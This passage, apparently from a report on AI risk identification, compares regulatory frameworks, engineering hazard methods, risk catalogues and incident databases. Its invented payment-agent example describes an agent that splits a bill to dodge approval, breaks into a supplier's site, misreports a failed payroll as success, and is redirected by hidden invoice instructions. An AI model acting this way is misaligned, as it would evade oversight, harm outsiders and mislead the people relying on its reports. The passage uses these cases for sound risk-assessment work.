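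Anthropic uses a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other regulation. It describes its separate Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy that reflects what it thinks best practice should be. The company can add a risk to that policy without waiting for legislators, but regulators may have little power to enforce a commitment that appears only there.

### Guidance and proposals without legal force

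*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1), voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers only risks from misuse. Its second public draft came out in January 2025. It recommends that developers start by drawing up threat profiles, which describe who might misuse a model and what harm they might do with it. It also recommends that developers compare a planned model with existing ones to estimate its abilities before they build it.

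NIST's approach has no fixed list of harms, because developers can keep adding threat profiles. But it covers only deliberate misuse. A developer that used only this guidance would have no particular reason to look for harms that involve no malicious user, such as a model escaping control by itself or a chatbot harming lonely people by agreeing with them.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposed the fuller scheme from which Stelling and colleagues took their scoring criteria. Under this scheme, a developer first classifies the known risks in the research literature and justifies any that it leaves out. It then looks for unknown risks through open-ended red-teaming by its own staff and by outsiders. Finally, it models the steps by which each risk, including any new ones the red-teamers found, could lead to harm.

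Under this scheme, a developer that dismissed the mental health risk would have to document its reasons, which the Code doesn't clearly require. Red-teamers would also have the explicit job of finding new risks. The scheme still leaves a lot to judgement, because a developer has to decide when a strange test result deserves its own risk model.

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025. It sorts risks into misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks. "Systemic" here refers to harms from the wide spread of AI through society, which differs from the EU's legal meaning. Under the framework, developers analyse each risk by looking at the environment where the model operates, the source of the threat and the capability that makes the harm possible.

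This taxonomy is much wider than California's, and the chatbot risk would probably fit somewhere in it. But the two organisations concentrate on cyber offence, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control when they set "red lines" for outcomes that developers must not allow and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. These four risks are very close to the EU's four. The overlap between the EU's list and the one from Shanghai is some evidence that these risks belong on any list. It is weaker evidence that the list is complete, because both groups drew on much of the same research.

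### A closed list or an open process

With a closed list, developers know before they train a model which risks they will have to test for, and their competitors face the same requirements. A closed list is also easier to enforce, because a small regulator can check whether a framework covers each item much more reliably than it can judge whether a company thought hard enough about what might go wrong.

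The main disadvantage is delay, because somebody has to notice a new risk, persuade legislators that it matters and get the text changed. Even the Code's fixed part could lag behind, since the AI Office only has to review the Code every two years, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. With an open process, a provider can start work on a new risk as soon as someone describes it.

But an open process makes it easier for providers to avoid inconvenient conclusions. MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* criticised an earlier version of the Code for giving providers significant discretion to decide whether election manipulation had reached the required level. The final version gives them similar discretion over all risks outside the four it specifies.

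Combining a fixed minimum with an open search for other risks, as the Code does, seems better than using either alone, but companies may treat the minimum as the whole list. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers only the four risks in the Code's minimum. METR's (2025) sample framework, based mainly on the Code, covers the same four and leaves space for others, but a company has to decide to add them.

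Regulators could make the open part easier to check by requiring providers to submit the candidate risks they rejected, with a short reason for each. The AI Office could then compare the lists instead of reassessing every decision, and would notice if one company had dismissed a risk that three others had identified. The comparison wouldn't reveal a risk that none of the companies had thought of.

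## Starting from what a model can do or from the harm feared

A provider that has to look beyond the EU's four risks needs a way to find other risks. It can start from what the model can do and ask who could get hurt, which is a capability-first search, or start from a harm and ask what would have to go wrong to cause it, which is a threat-model-first search. Safety engineers describe this as a choice between forward and backward reasoning.

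Developers start both from the harms they fear and from what a model can do. Meta works backward from catastrophic outcomes, while Anthropic's sabotage pathways start from a model with a lot of access. When setting thresholds, though, developers most often define unacceptable risk by a level of model performance that triggers safeguards, rather than by how likely and severe a harm would be, Ziosi and colleagues report.

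Developers start with capabilities partly for a practical reason, which is that they can test a model but not the whole world around it. A new ability may also appear before anyone has thought of a harm it could cause. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason. It separates hazards of incompetence, where an AI system fails at something people want, from hazards of competence, where it succeeds at something they don't want. The paper expects hazards of competence to cause the larger harms and considers them harder to predict, because a system can reach a goal in harmful ways that nobody specified in advance. Checking whether the system works as intended won't reveal these hazards.

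Critics mostly object to stopping at capabilities. Ziosi and colleagues argue that safeguards become harder to justify and calibrate once developers no longer tie them to a concrete accident. Some harms, such as those to fundamental rights, don't show up in model performance. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, calls for assessors to describe how harms arise through people, institutions and technology together. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI safety cases "focus squarely on the capabilities" of models, whereas safety engineers begin with the system and its context.

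These are good objections, but people can only work backward from harms they have already thought of.

### HAZOP and failure mode analysis

Engineers in older industries have tools for searching in both directions. In chemical plants and refineries, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is probably the most widely used way to identify hazards, according to Feltoe (2013), in *HAZOP failure*. A team goes through a design line by line, looking for ways the plant could depart from what its designers intended:

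1. Choose one part of the plant, such as a tank, and write down what it should do.
2. Choose a parameter, such as level, flow or temperature.
3. Combine the parameter with a guideword such as "no", "more" or "less" to get a possible deviation.
4. List what could cause the deviation and what would follow from it.
5. Note the existing protection, and give someone the job of closing any gap.
6. Repeat for the other guidewords, parameters and parts.

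*Risk analysis of a distillation unit* (Taylor, Hansen and colleagues, 1982) applied the method to a Danish unit that separated methanol from another product. For example, combining "more" with "level" for the feed tank gives an overfilled tank, which could spill flammable methanol. An overflow pipe back to the tanker that delivers the liquid protects against this.

The HAZOP meetings took three people two six-hour days. They discussed each problem for a few minutes, and if they couldn't solve it they wrote it on an action sheet with the name of the person responsible. Anthropic spent much longer, six months, on its pilot sabotage report, although the unit the HAZOP covered was also far simpler to analyse.

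In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers divide a system into its elements and ask how each one could fail, why, with what effects, and what controls exist. A valve might stick open, or a sensor might read too low. They reason mainly forward, from the failed part to its effects, although Ziosi and colleagues group FMEA with the backward techniques. In HAZOP, the team also reasons in both directions, from a deviation back to its causes and forward to its consequences.

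Both tools depend on knowing what the system is for, which is a problem with general-purpose models. A model that helps a criminal exactly as requested hasn't failed in the sense that a valve fails. The tools fit a particular deployment better, because it usually has a definite purpose.

### Fishbone diagrams and STPA

The simplest backward tool is the fishbone diagram, described in *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023). Analysts write the unwanted event at the head of a fish and draw a bone for each category of cause, such as equipment, people, environment, methods, management and money. They then keep asking "why?" or "how might that occur?" until the answers stop being useful. For a failed aircraft tyre, one cause under equipment could be mismatched tyres, and they could be mismatched because someone replaced an old tyre with a newer version.

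The diagram takes little time, and Koessler and Schuett think analysts are less likely to miss causes with it than with plain brainstorming. But if analysts leave out a category, they miss every cause in it. The diagram also can't represent a loop, such as two companies that each cut their testing because they fear the other will release first.

Nuclear engineers have combined forward and backward reasoning since the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975. In a fault tree, they start with an event such as damage to the reactor core and work back through the combinations of failures that could produce it. They join causes with AND if all must happen, and with OR if any one is enough. In an event tree, they start with something like a loss of coolant and follow what happens as each safety system works or fails. They can then assign probabilities to the branches.

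System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a newer backward method for complex systems, especially those with software. Its inventors wanted to catch accidents that come from interactions between parts as well as from broken parts. Koessler and Schuett describe the following steps:

1. Define the system, including only parts that the organisation has some control over.
2. List the losses to avoid, such as deaths or a damaged aircraft. Then list the states of the system that could lead to a loss, such as a plane leaving its runway, and turn each one into a constraint, such as "the plane stays on the runway". (STPA analysts call these states hazards, which is a narrower use of the word than usual.)
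3. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to what, and what feedback comes back.
4. Look for unsafe control actions. A controller might fail to give a command, give it in the wrong circumstances, give it too early or too late, or stop it too soon or let it run too long.
5. Work out what could cause each unsafe control action.

Suppose a plane brakes automatically, but its crew can also brake by hand. One unsafe control action is the crew not braking when the automatic system brakes too little. Analysts then look for reasons the braking might go wrong. For example, wheel-speed signals can briefly drop to zero during anti-skid braking, which gives the automatic controllers wrong information about the wheels. An engineer who looked only for broken parts could easily miss this.

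### One coding agent, searched both ways

Suppose a software company gives the live credentials for its payment account to a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code by itself. The agent maintains the billing software, pays suppliers and runs the monthly payroll. It can make payments of up to $10,000 each without approval. The finance manager approves larger payments, reads a weekly report that the agent writes, and can withdraw the credentials.

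An analyst working forward starts with what the agent can do. It can run code unattended, so it might retry a payment after a network error and pay the same invoice twice, or copy real customer records into test data that outside contractors can read. Because it reads documents and acts on them, a criminal could hide instructions in an invoice and have money sent to the wrong account. Because it is good at getting around obstacles, it might split an $18,000 bill into two payments to avoid waiting for approval, or break into a supplier's website to fetch a missing invoice.

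An analyst using STPA starts by listing losses. Suppose these are the company losing money and staff or suppliers going unpaid. The main commands are to send a payment, approve a payment and withdraw the credentials.

If the agent doesn't send the salaries, staff go unpaid. This could happen if the credentials expired overnight and the agent's code recorded the failed attempt as a success. Sending a payment is unsafe if the agent has already paid the invoice or if a criminal has changed the bank details. The manager might not review an $18,000 bill because it arrived as two smaller payments. The manager might also withdraw the credentials too late, since up to a week can pass before the next report. Withdrawing them halfway through payroll would leave half the staff unpaid.

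| Hazard | Capability-first | Threat-model-first |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays an invoice twice | Found | Found |
| Hidden instructions redirect a payment | Found | Found |
| The agent splits a bill to avoid approval | Found | Found |
| The agent copies customer records into test data | Found | **Missed** |
| The agent breaks into a supplier's website | Found | **Missed** |
| Salaries don't go out, but the agent records success | **Missed** | Found |
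| The manager learns of bad payments up to a week late | **Missed** | Found |
| The manager withdraws the credentials during payroll | **Missed** | Found |

The backward search missed two hazards because its list covered only losses to the company and its creditors. Adding "outsiders come to harm" would catch both, but someone has to think of adding it. Such harm is a realistic concern. Break-ins at outside organisations led the European Commission to question OpenAI and Anthropic.

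The forward search started from what the agent could do, so it missed the other three hazards, which begin with something the agent doesn't do or with how the finance manager works.

A quick HAZOP would fill one of these gaps. If the intention is to make every approved payment once, in full and on time, the guide word "no" leads to the missing salaries, "more" to the double payment, and "less" to suppliers who receive only part of what they are owed.

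This example is invented, and a good analyst could find any of the eight hazards by starting from either capabilities or threat models. The capability-first search found five of the eight and the threat-model-first search found six, and together they found all eight. That makes the combined search look better than it is, because the table wouldn't include a hazard that both searches missed.

### Attempts to bring these tools to AI

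Koessler and Schuett made the broadest review of risk assessment techniques that AI companies could borrow from other fields. Starting from an international standard on risk assessment, they collected more than 100 techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They dropped those that only suit business risks, don't account for unlikely disasters, or help people perform routine tasks reliably. They also dropped many techniques for checking hardware reliability, because they thought hardware failures mattered much less for catastrophic AI risk and doubted that these techniques suited systems as complex as AI.

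Koessler and Schuett's final list had ten techniques, but only three were for identifying risks: scenario analysis, the fishbone method and risk taxonomies. The list left out HAZOP and FMEA, and it included STPA as a tool for analysing risks. The two researchers recommended the fishbone method because it is quick enough to try out. They recommended STPA less strongly, which takes a long time to learn and use.

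Koessler and Schuett also reported that STPA's inventors claim it finds more causes of accidents than other techniques, while others think it finds different causes rather than more. Even if it only finds different ones, that is a reason to use it alongside another technique, as Koessler and Schuett advise for novel and uncertain problems generally.

Their paper is a review with suggestions, so it doesn't show how many hazards developers would find with these techniques in practice. They also said that borrowed techniques wouldn't be enough and that AI companies would need methods of their own.

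*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani et al., 2022) looked at how failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and system theoretic process analysis (STPA) might apply to machine learning. Rismani and colleagues chose these methods because engineers use both early in development, FMEA to make a system more reliable and STPA to find its unsafe states. STPA doesn't focus on failures or on how likely a risk is.

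If a hiring model consistently gives lower scores to applicants with gaps in their employment, an engineer checking reliability might find nothing wrong, because the model does the same thing every time. An analyst using STPA, who started with the loss "qualified people unfairly lose jobs", would have a reason to examine those scores. STPA also suits new models because it doesn't require failure rates, and developers rarely have good ones for a new model.

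Wisakanto and colleagues went further and designed a method specifically for AI. They divide the search into four kinds of "aspect":

- **Capabilities:** what the system can do, such as plan or write code.
- **Domain knowledge:** what it knows about, such as biology or human psychology.
- **Affordances:** what its surroundings let it do, such as use the internet or a payment account.
- **Impact domains:** where harm could land, such as a person's privacy, a power grid or an ecosystem.

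Assessors work forward from the first three categories and backward from the last. They break each category into groups, then into single aspects, clusters of hazards and individual hazards. The method comes with a workbook to guide them.

In bottleneck analysis, they imagine one aspect at the highest level plausible for the system and hold the others fixed. For the payment agent, they might imagine it being as skilled as plausible at finding software flaws, which would probably lead them to the break-in at the supplier. They also consider hazards that come from competence, such as the split bill, and from incompetence, such as the unrecorded payroll failure. Asking about both would have helped them find a hazard that the forward search missed.

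The third analysis covers combinations of capabilities. Reading invoices from strangers and making payments from a trusted list are each fairly harmless alone, but an agent that does both can be tricked by instructions hidden in an invoice. Wisakanto and colleagues describe a similar sequence in which someone plants a document in an AI system's knowledge base and the system later forwards private data to an outsider.

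Fifty aspects can be combined into 1,225 pairs or 19,600 groups of three. Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to consider pairs, but for larger groups they suggest cataloguing threats that people already know or can think of, instead of checking every combination. This is sensible, but it makes the search less systematic for larger groups, where hazards are hardest to imagine.

They openly accept this kind of trade-off. They prefer breadth to detail, or "a mediocre answer to the right question", and they say nobody can list every way AI could cause harm. They base their argument for the method's coverage mainly on how they built the categories. The categories look broader than those in most frameworks, especially because they include affordances, but plausible categories don't show how much assessors find with them.

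### How much the older industries miss

Process engineers have tried to make that measurement for their own methods. Taylor and colleagues defined completeness in two ways: the share of potential sources of risk that an analysis finds, or the share of the total expected loss. If one of a plant's ten hazards accounts for 80% of the expected loss, a team that finds only the other nine scores 90% on the first measure and 20% on the second. The second measure matters more for catastrophic risks.

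Either way, the team needs to know the total, including what it missed. To address this, Taylor and colleagues suggested that a team compare its results with those of a method that is complete within narrow limits, with accidents at similar plants, or with what later happens at its own plant.

At the distillation unit, engineers added some of the safety equipment only when checks before start-up showed that the initial analysis had overlooked the need for it. The team had also excluded accidents during repair and maintenance from the analysis.

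Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, produced more general figures. They collected 51 descriptions of accidents and disturbances from seven Finnish process plants and added 18 from a databank. For each, they judged which contributing factors analysts would have identified by applying four methods to the whole plant: HAZOP, FMEA, a method for finding operator errors, and one for tracing management failures.

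Overall, they judged that the methods would have identified 55% of the contributing factors. The figure was 66% for physical equipment, 49% for human actions, and 33% for management and information. Maintenance errors, design errors, and operators misjudging the state of the process were among the hardest to identify.

Suokas and Pyy judged what the methods would have found, already knowing what had gone wrong, so these figures don't measure how real HAZOP teams performed. Hindsight may have made some factors look easier to find than they were, and the data are old. Still, a method that misses nearly half of the contributing factors in a fairly well-understood industry is far from complete.

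*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes how seven teams from across Europe analysed the same ammonia storage plant. The teams had the same documents and shared the answers to their questions. Some worked down from a possible accident to its causes, while others worked up from deviations and failures, as in HAZOP.

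Teams that ranked the hazards by probability broadly agreed on the order, though their frequency estimates differed greatly. But teams that used a deterministic approach, which doesn't rely on probabilities, could rank the hazards completely differently. The choice of method can therefore affect which of the identified hazards an organisation keeps.

As recently as 2017, Cameron, Mannan and colleagues, in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, called hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessment and noted that neither HAZOP nor FMEA guarantees completeness. Poor results can also come from how a study is run. Feltoe holds the team leader mainly responsible for the quality of a HAZOP, and adds that a badly run organisation can also spoil one.

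The Finnish percentages shouldn't be applied directly to AI, but they give a rough sense of how much a search that finds nothing should lower the estimated probability of a hazard. Suppose again that there is a 50% chance that an important hazard exists. If a search has a 55% chance of finding it, then finding nothing lowers the probability to about 31%. If the search has a 33% chance, as for management and information, the probability only falls to about 40%.

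AI developers probably do worse than this. Jackson and colleagues note that the classical methods assume engineers can specify most failures in advance, an assumption that poorly fits a general-purpose model. Many AI hazards also involve people and organisations, where the Finnish figures were lowest. But developers have the advantage of being able to run a model thousands of times to see what it does, and they can automate part of that search.

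Using two methods should find more hazards than using one. If two searches each found 55% of hazards and their misses were unrelated, together they would find about 80%, since 1 − 0.45² ≈ 0.80. In practice the total would be lower because the misses are related, especially if the same people do both searches with the same assumptions.

In *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, Taylor (1981) set a more modest standard, that analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which they haven't investigated. A developer could meet it by recording which types of harm its staff considered. For the payment agent, staff would record that the backward search covered losses to the company and the people it pays, and that nobody had considered losses to anyone else.

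## Literature reviews, risk catalogues and incident records

The analyst who forgot about losses to outsiders could have noticed the gap by comparing the list of losses with somebody else's. Plenty of people have published lists of AI risks, and the EU Code names literature reviews and incident databases among the sources a provider can use. A review turns this material into candidate risks in five steps:

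1. Search for papers, reports and incident records, and decide which are relevant.
2. Extract each risk they describe, along with its source.
3. Merge entries that describe the same risk in different words.
4. Classify what remains, which makes it easier to see which areas are thin.
5. Compare the result with the developer's own list. For each risk the list lacks, either add it or write down why not.

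Merging duplicate risks can take a lot of manual work. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected risks from the model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Their software treated two entries as duplicates if both the wording and the meaning were close enough, but this only partly worked. Two of the researchers then went through 3,588 entries by hand and cut them to 2,863. They kept specific versions of general risks, such as a model failing on one particular dialect, because merging these would lose the detail that makes an entry useful.

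### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The best-known catalogue is the AI Risk Repository, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland maintain. It has 1,725 entries from 74 documents. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024, revised March 2026) describes how the researchers built the catalogue.

The reviewers searched for documents that propose a general classification of AI risks and found 17,288 records. They screened these with software that learned from their early decisions and showed them the records most likely to be relevant first. They stopped after 50 irrelevant records in a row, provided some other conditions also held, and left 9,343 records unscreened. To test the search, they had chosen four key papers that it should find. One of them had not appeared when they were otherwise ready to stop, because the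 software had ranked it several thousand places down the list. With a different model, it appeared within the first two records.

Only 21 of the first 43 documents came from the keyword search. The researchers found another 13 by following citations, and experts suggested the other nine. A developer that relied on keyword searches alone would probably miss many relevant documents.

Slattery and colleagues copied out each risk as its authors had described it. They then took an existing classification, tried to fit the risks into it, changed it to accommodate the ones that didn't fit, and repeated this until the categories were stable. They ended up with two schemes. The causal one records whether a human or an AI causes the risk, whether the outcome is intended, and whether it happens before or after deployment, with an "other" option for each. The domain one has 24 subdomains in seven groups:

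- **Discrimination and toxicity**, such as a model working worse for some groups of people.
- **Privacy and security**, such as leaks of personal data.
- **Misinformation**, such as false answers that users believe.
- **Malicious actors and misuse**, such as fraud, cyberattacks and weapons.
- **Human-computer interaction**, such as overreliance on AI.
- **Socioeconomic and environmental harm**, such as job losses or concentration of power.
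- **AI system safety, failures and limitations**, such as AI pursuing its own goals.

For example, hidden instructions in an invoice that redirect a payment are a human, intentional, post-deployment risk and belong under privacy and security. The chatbot that deepens its users' isolation is an unintentional, post-deployment risk and fits the subdomain on overreliance, whose description mentions emotional dependence.

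About 62% of the risks arise after deployment and only 13% before it. The literature therefore covers less of what could go wrong inside an AI company, where several of the sabotage pathways Anthropic describes would take place.

### What one source leaves out

The average document covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, so a developer that relied on a single typical source would miss two thirds of them. Coverage ranges from 1 to 20 subdomains, so no single document includes all 24.

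The sources tend to discuss the same risks, which limits the benefit of reading more of them. More than three quarters of the 74 documents discuss system safety and failures, and a similar share discuss socioeconomic harm. But only about 7% discuss risks from several AI systems interacting, and only two discuss the welfare of AI systems. If a developer picked ten of the documents at random, the chance of getting at least one of those two would be 1 − (64 × 63)/(74 × 73), or about 25%. The chance of getting at least one that discusses interacting systems would be roughly 50%.

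These figures probably flatter the sources, since a document can count as covering a subdomain without saying much about it.

Ziosi and colleagues point to two other catalogues that are deliberately narrower: MITRE ATLAS, which lists ways of attacking AI systems, and a top-ten list of security risks from the software security group OWASP. IBM's *AI Risk Atlas* (2025) comes with tools for linking several catalogues, which should make it easier to use more than one.

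### How incidents get into the databases

Researchers mostly write about harms that might happen, while incident databases record reported events. Rao and colleagues compared the two using the Repository and the AI Incident Database, a public collection run largely by volunteers. Malicious use made up 22% of the incidents, 17% of the researchers' risks and only 4% of the risks in model cards. Socioeconomic and environmental harm made up 18% of the researchers' risks but 4% of the incidents. These percentages are shares of entries, so they don't measure how common or serious each harm is, but the differences suggest that a developer should look at both kinds of source.

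People submit reports to the AI Incident Database, usually after coming across a news article. Human editors then check the submissions and group reports of the same event. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found that 123 named people had made 84% of the 5,866 submissions received by 2026.

The other large collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), is mostly automatic. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the system retrieves AI-related events from a news service, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated stories.

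The OECD's monitor had 9,218 incidents when the volunteers' database had 1,460. Some of that difference comes from how the monitor counts incidents. It processes news in four-day windows, so it can count an article published a week after the first reports as a second incident. It also picks up trend stories that aren't about any single event.

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass to enter an incident database. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise that AI was responsible, record it and report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit its definitions. Suppose, for illustration, that a dramatic chatbot failure has a 90% chance of passing each filter. It would have about a 53% chance of entering the database, while a quieter harm with a 50% chance at each filter would have less than a 2% chance. If the two harms were equally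 common, the chatbot failure would appear in the database about 34 times as often.

As an example of a harm likely to be missed, they describe a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country. No single victim can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone identifying the pattern. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, add that volunteers submit only a tiny fraction of the incidents that reach the press, and that almost all of these submissions come from English-language reports.

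Incident records can miss harms that develop slowly. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 incidents involving children, found that emotional dependency and subtle persuasion rarely produce a reportable event. Such harms from chatbots could therefore be widespread and still look negligible in the incident data. Developers can use incident records as evidence that a hazard exists, but should be cautious about using them to rule one out.

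The records also tend to include little information about causes. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), public databases lack the activity logs, system details and tool information that investigators would need to work out why an agent did something. Regulators may get better information, because the EU and California both require developers to report some serious incidents. But neither requires the authorities to publish those reports, so developers may learn little from each other's incidents.

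### Objections to catalogues

Koessler and Schuett recommend taxonomies but warn that they can convey a false sense of completeness. This warning applies to the Repository. Slattery and colleagues suggest that organisations use its 24 subdomains as a checklist, and that they can demonstrate due diligence by documenting how they address each relevant one. Using this checklist is much better than using none, but one subdomain, "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", includes weapons development, persuasion, hacking and self-proliferation, and a company could tick it off after testing for only one of these.

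Broad headings also don't help analysts decide which failures to look for. The payment agent that recorded a failed payroll as a success would fit under "lack of capability or robustness", but an analyst who reads that phrase is unlikely to think of expired credentials.

The entries vary so much in detail that they are hard to compare or count. Some of the risks that Rao and colleagues extracted were as vague as "generates confusion", while others named the exact type of image file that causes trouble. The Repository mixes broad categories with their subcategories, and it doesn't record how likely or severe any of them is. Slattery and colleagues had one person code each risk and haven't yet tested whether outsiders would classify risks the same way.

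Repetition makes a catalogue look bigger than it is. Of the 64,116 model cards with a section on risks, 96% had text that exactly duplicated another card's. The academic literature is much less repetitive, but the Repository's 1,725 entries include many versions of the same concern, so the total is a poor guide to how many different risks there are.

New risks also reach the AI Risk Repository after a delay. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) lists nine documents added that December, five of them from 2023 or 2024. The previous update was in April. The selection rules probably cause a longer delay than the schedule does. Slattery and colleagues exclude documents about a single category of risk, so a paper that describes one new hazard doesn't qualify. The hazard enters the Repository only after somebody includes it in a broader classification and the Repository's team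 adds that document.

### Keeping catalogues current with language models

People can't label every incident by hand, so several groups now use language models for this work. By 2024, volunteers and researchers had applied one detailed harm taxonomy to only 214 entries in the AI Incident Database, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024).

The models are fairly good at sorting risks into known categories. When Rao and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the Repository's entries into the seven domains, it agreed with the human coding 83% of the time, and some of the disagreements were over risks that fit two domains. In the earlier step of extracting risks from model cards, it matched human readers on 90% of a sample of 50 cards. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), the same model had an F1 score of 0.90 when labelling harms described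 in the news. F1 has a maximum of 1 and penalises both missed and wrong labels.

MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that tested eight newer models on harder tasks. Two experts and the models classified ten incidents in five ways, including by severity and by risk level under the EU AI Act. The experts often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for EU risk level. Four of the models did worse than chance on EU risk level. After the researchers clarified the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or beat the experts' level of agreement on all five classifications. This is encouraging, but ten incidents is a tiny sample, and the researchers tested the clarified instructions on the same incidents they had used to improve them.

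Citations were much less reliable. *LITMUS* (2026) had GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, list the risks of a proposed use of AI and cite supporting literature. The model got the authors right 38.7% of the time and the link or identifier right 24% of the time. A stronger model with access to a search engine would presumably do better, but for now someone still has to check that the cited papers exist.

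A model that sorts incidents accurately may still miss new kinds of risk. In the MIT pilot, the models had to choose one existing category for each incident, which would hide any that didn't fit. Slattery and colleagues improved their own scheme by studying the risks that didn't fit it, and added AI security vulnerabilities and competition between developers as a result. Letting the model answer "none of these" and having a person read the results would be an easy improvement.

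### Most of what frameworks leave out is already in print

Defenders of literature reviews can accept most of these objections. A review is worth doing if assessors learn from it about hazards that somebody else already knows about, like the poison in John's container, and they can learn about such hazards from an incomplete catalogue.

Published sources seem to describe many hazards that frameworks don't track. On a rough matching, a framework that tracks CBRN weapons, cyberattack, loss of control and automated AI research touches about three of the Repository's 24 subdomains. The Repository also includes manipulation, discrimination, fake intimate images and emotional dependence on chatbots, which most frameworks don't track. Nobody can count the hazards that no one has described, so it's impossible to show that most untracked risks are in print, but most of the omissions that critics have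 pointed to so far are.

A single developer's framework is short enough for a person to compare with the 24 subdomains by hand. *Unmitigated?* (2026) made a similar comparison for the world's largest companies, using a language model to match the AI risks they acknowledge to the same subdomains.

Deciding what to do with the missing risks is harder. Campos and colleagues would let a developer exclude a known risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model. Cohere does nearly the opposite, excluding some risks because the research on them is immature. Under the stricter rule, a developer would keep a risk with weak evidence on the list until someone had analysed it.

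Developers surely know about many of the 21 subdomains already, and for those they benefit from having to give a reason. They are more likely to learn something from the rarer entries, such as risks from interacting AI systems, and from recent papers on single hazards. The Repository leaves those papers out, so developers would have to search for them separately.

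## Breaking a risk into steps and asking experts for probabilities

Once a developer has found a risk such as "fraud" in a catalogue, it can use risk modelling to work out what would have to happen before anyone lost money. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk modelling as two tasks that belong together: laying out the steps from a hazard to a harm, and estimating how likely and how severe the result would be. A well-formed scenario also names the conditions that must already hold and the safeguards that could stop the harm.

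Campos and colleagues put this work after the search for risks in their scheme, but it can also turn up new ones. Take a fraud in which criminals use AI to imitate a chief executive's voice and talk an employee into sending money. The criminals have to:

1. find an employee who can make payments, and learn enough about the company to sound right
2. persuade that employee on the phone
3. move the money on before the bank freezes it.

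To move the money, the scammers need a bank account that nobody can trace to them, so they have to open one with false papers or pay a stranger to let them use theirs. A developer that had only thought about voice cloning therefore has a reason to check whether its model can forge identity documents. How quickly the bank's fraud team responds may also matter more than how good the fake voice is.

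### The arithmetic of a pathway

Once the steps are on paper, analysts can put numbers on them. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the approach of SaferAI, whose researchers also scored the developers' frameworks. For deliberate misuse, it comes down to this formula:

expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor × P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | steps 1 and 2) × damage per success

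Here are some invented numbers for the voice fraud, with and without an AI that makes the phone call twice as likely to work:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 50 |
| Attempts per group per year | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of finding the right employee | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of persuading the employee | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Chance of moving the money in time | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Successes per year** | **1** | **2** |

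Without AI, the groups make 100 attempts a year, and each has a 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01 chance of success. If a success costs the victim $3 million, AI raises the expected harm from $3 million a year to $6 million.

SaferAI estimates the number of actors separately from the number of attempts because AI can both attract new criminals and let existing ones work faster. If AI also doubled both numbers in the example, there would be eight successes a year instead of two. A developer that only tested how convincing the voice was would miss most of that increase.

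Experts have to estimate each step's probability on the assumption that the earlier steps worked. For example, if half the groups are skilled and have a 90% chance at each of two steps, while the other half are unskilled and have a 10% chance, the average chance is 50% at each step. Multiplying the averages gives 25%, but the skilled groups complete both steps 81% of the time and the unskilled groups 1% of the time, so the correct overall probability is 41%. AI abilities also tend to rise together. Jackson and colleagues give the example of an AI that is good at writing malware and probably also good at helping it avoid detection, and they criticize most current risk models for treating such estimates as independent.

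### Pathways nobody wrote down

The criminals could also phone the company's bank and pretend to be the customer. If that worked three times a year, the true total without AI would be four successes a year, but the formula would still give one. An analyst who hadn't thought of the bank would see nothing odd in the result, because leaving out a pathway has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero.

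Statisticians can allow for this with a "leak" term, λ, the probability that the harm happens by a route outside the risk model. If the listed route has probability P and the two are independent, the chance of harm is 1 − (1 − λ)(1 − P). With P = 0.01 and λ = 0.03, this is about 0.04 per attempt. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the term matters but set it to zero to keep their first version simple. A nonzero value would have been a guess about routes nobody had described. Anthropic has the same problem with the part of its sabotage estimate that covers pathways outside its list of eight.

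Experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues draw on raised this worry about coverage, and the paper suggests that many current methods may give only lower bounds on risk. But a total is a lower bound only if the estimates for the listed pathways aren't too high.

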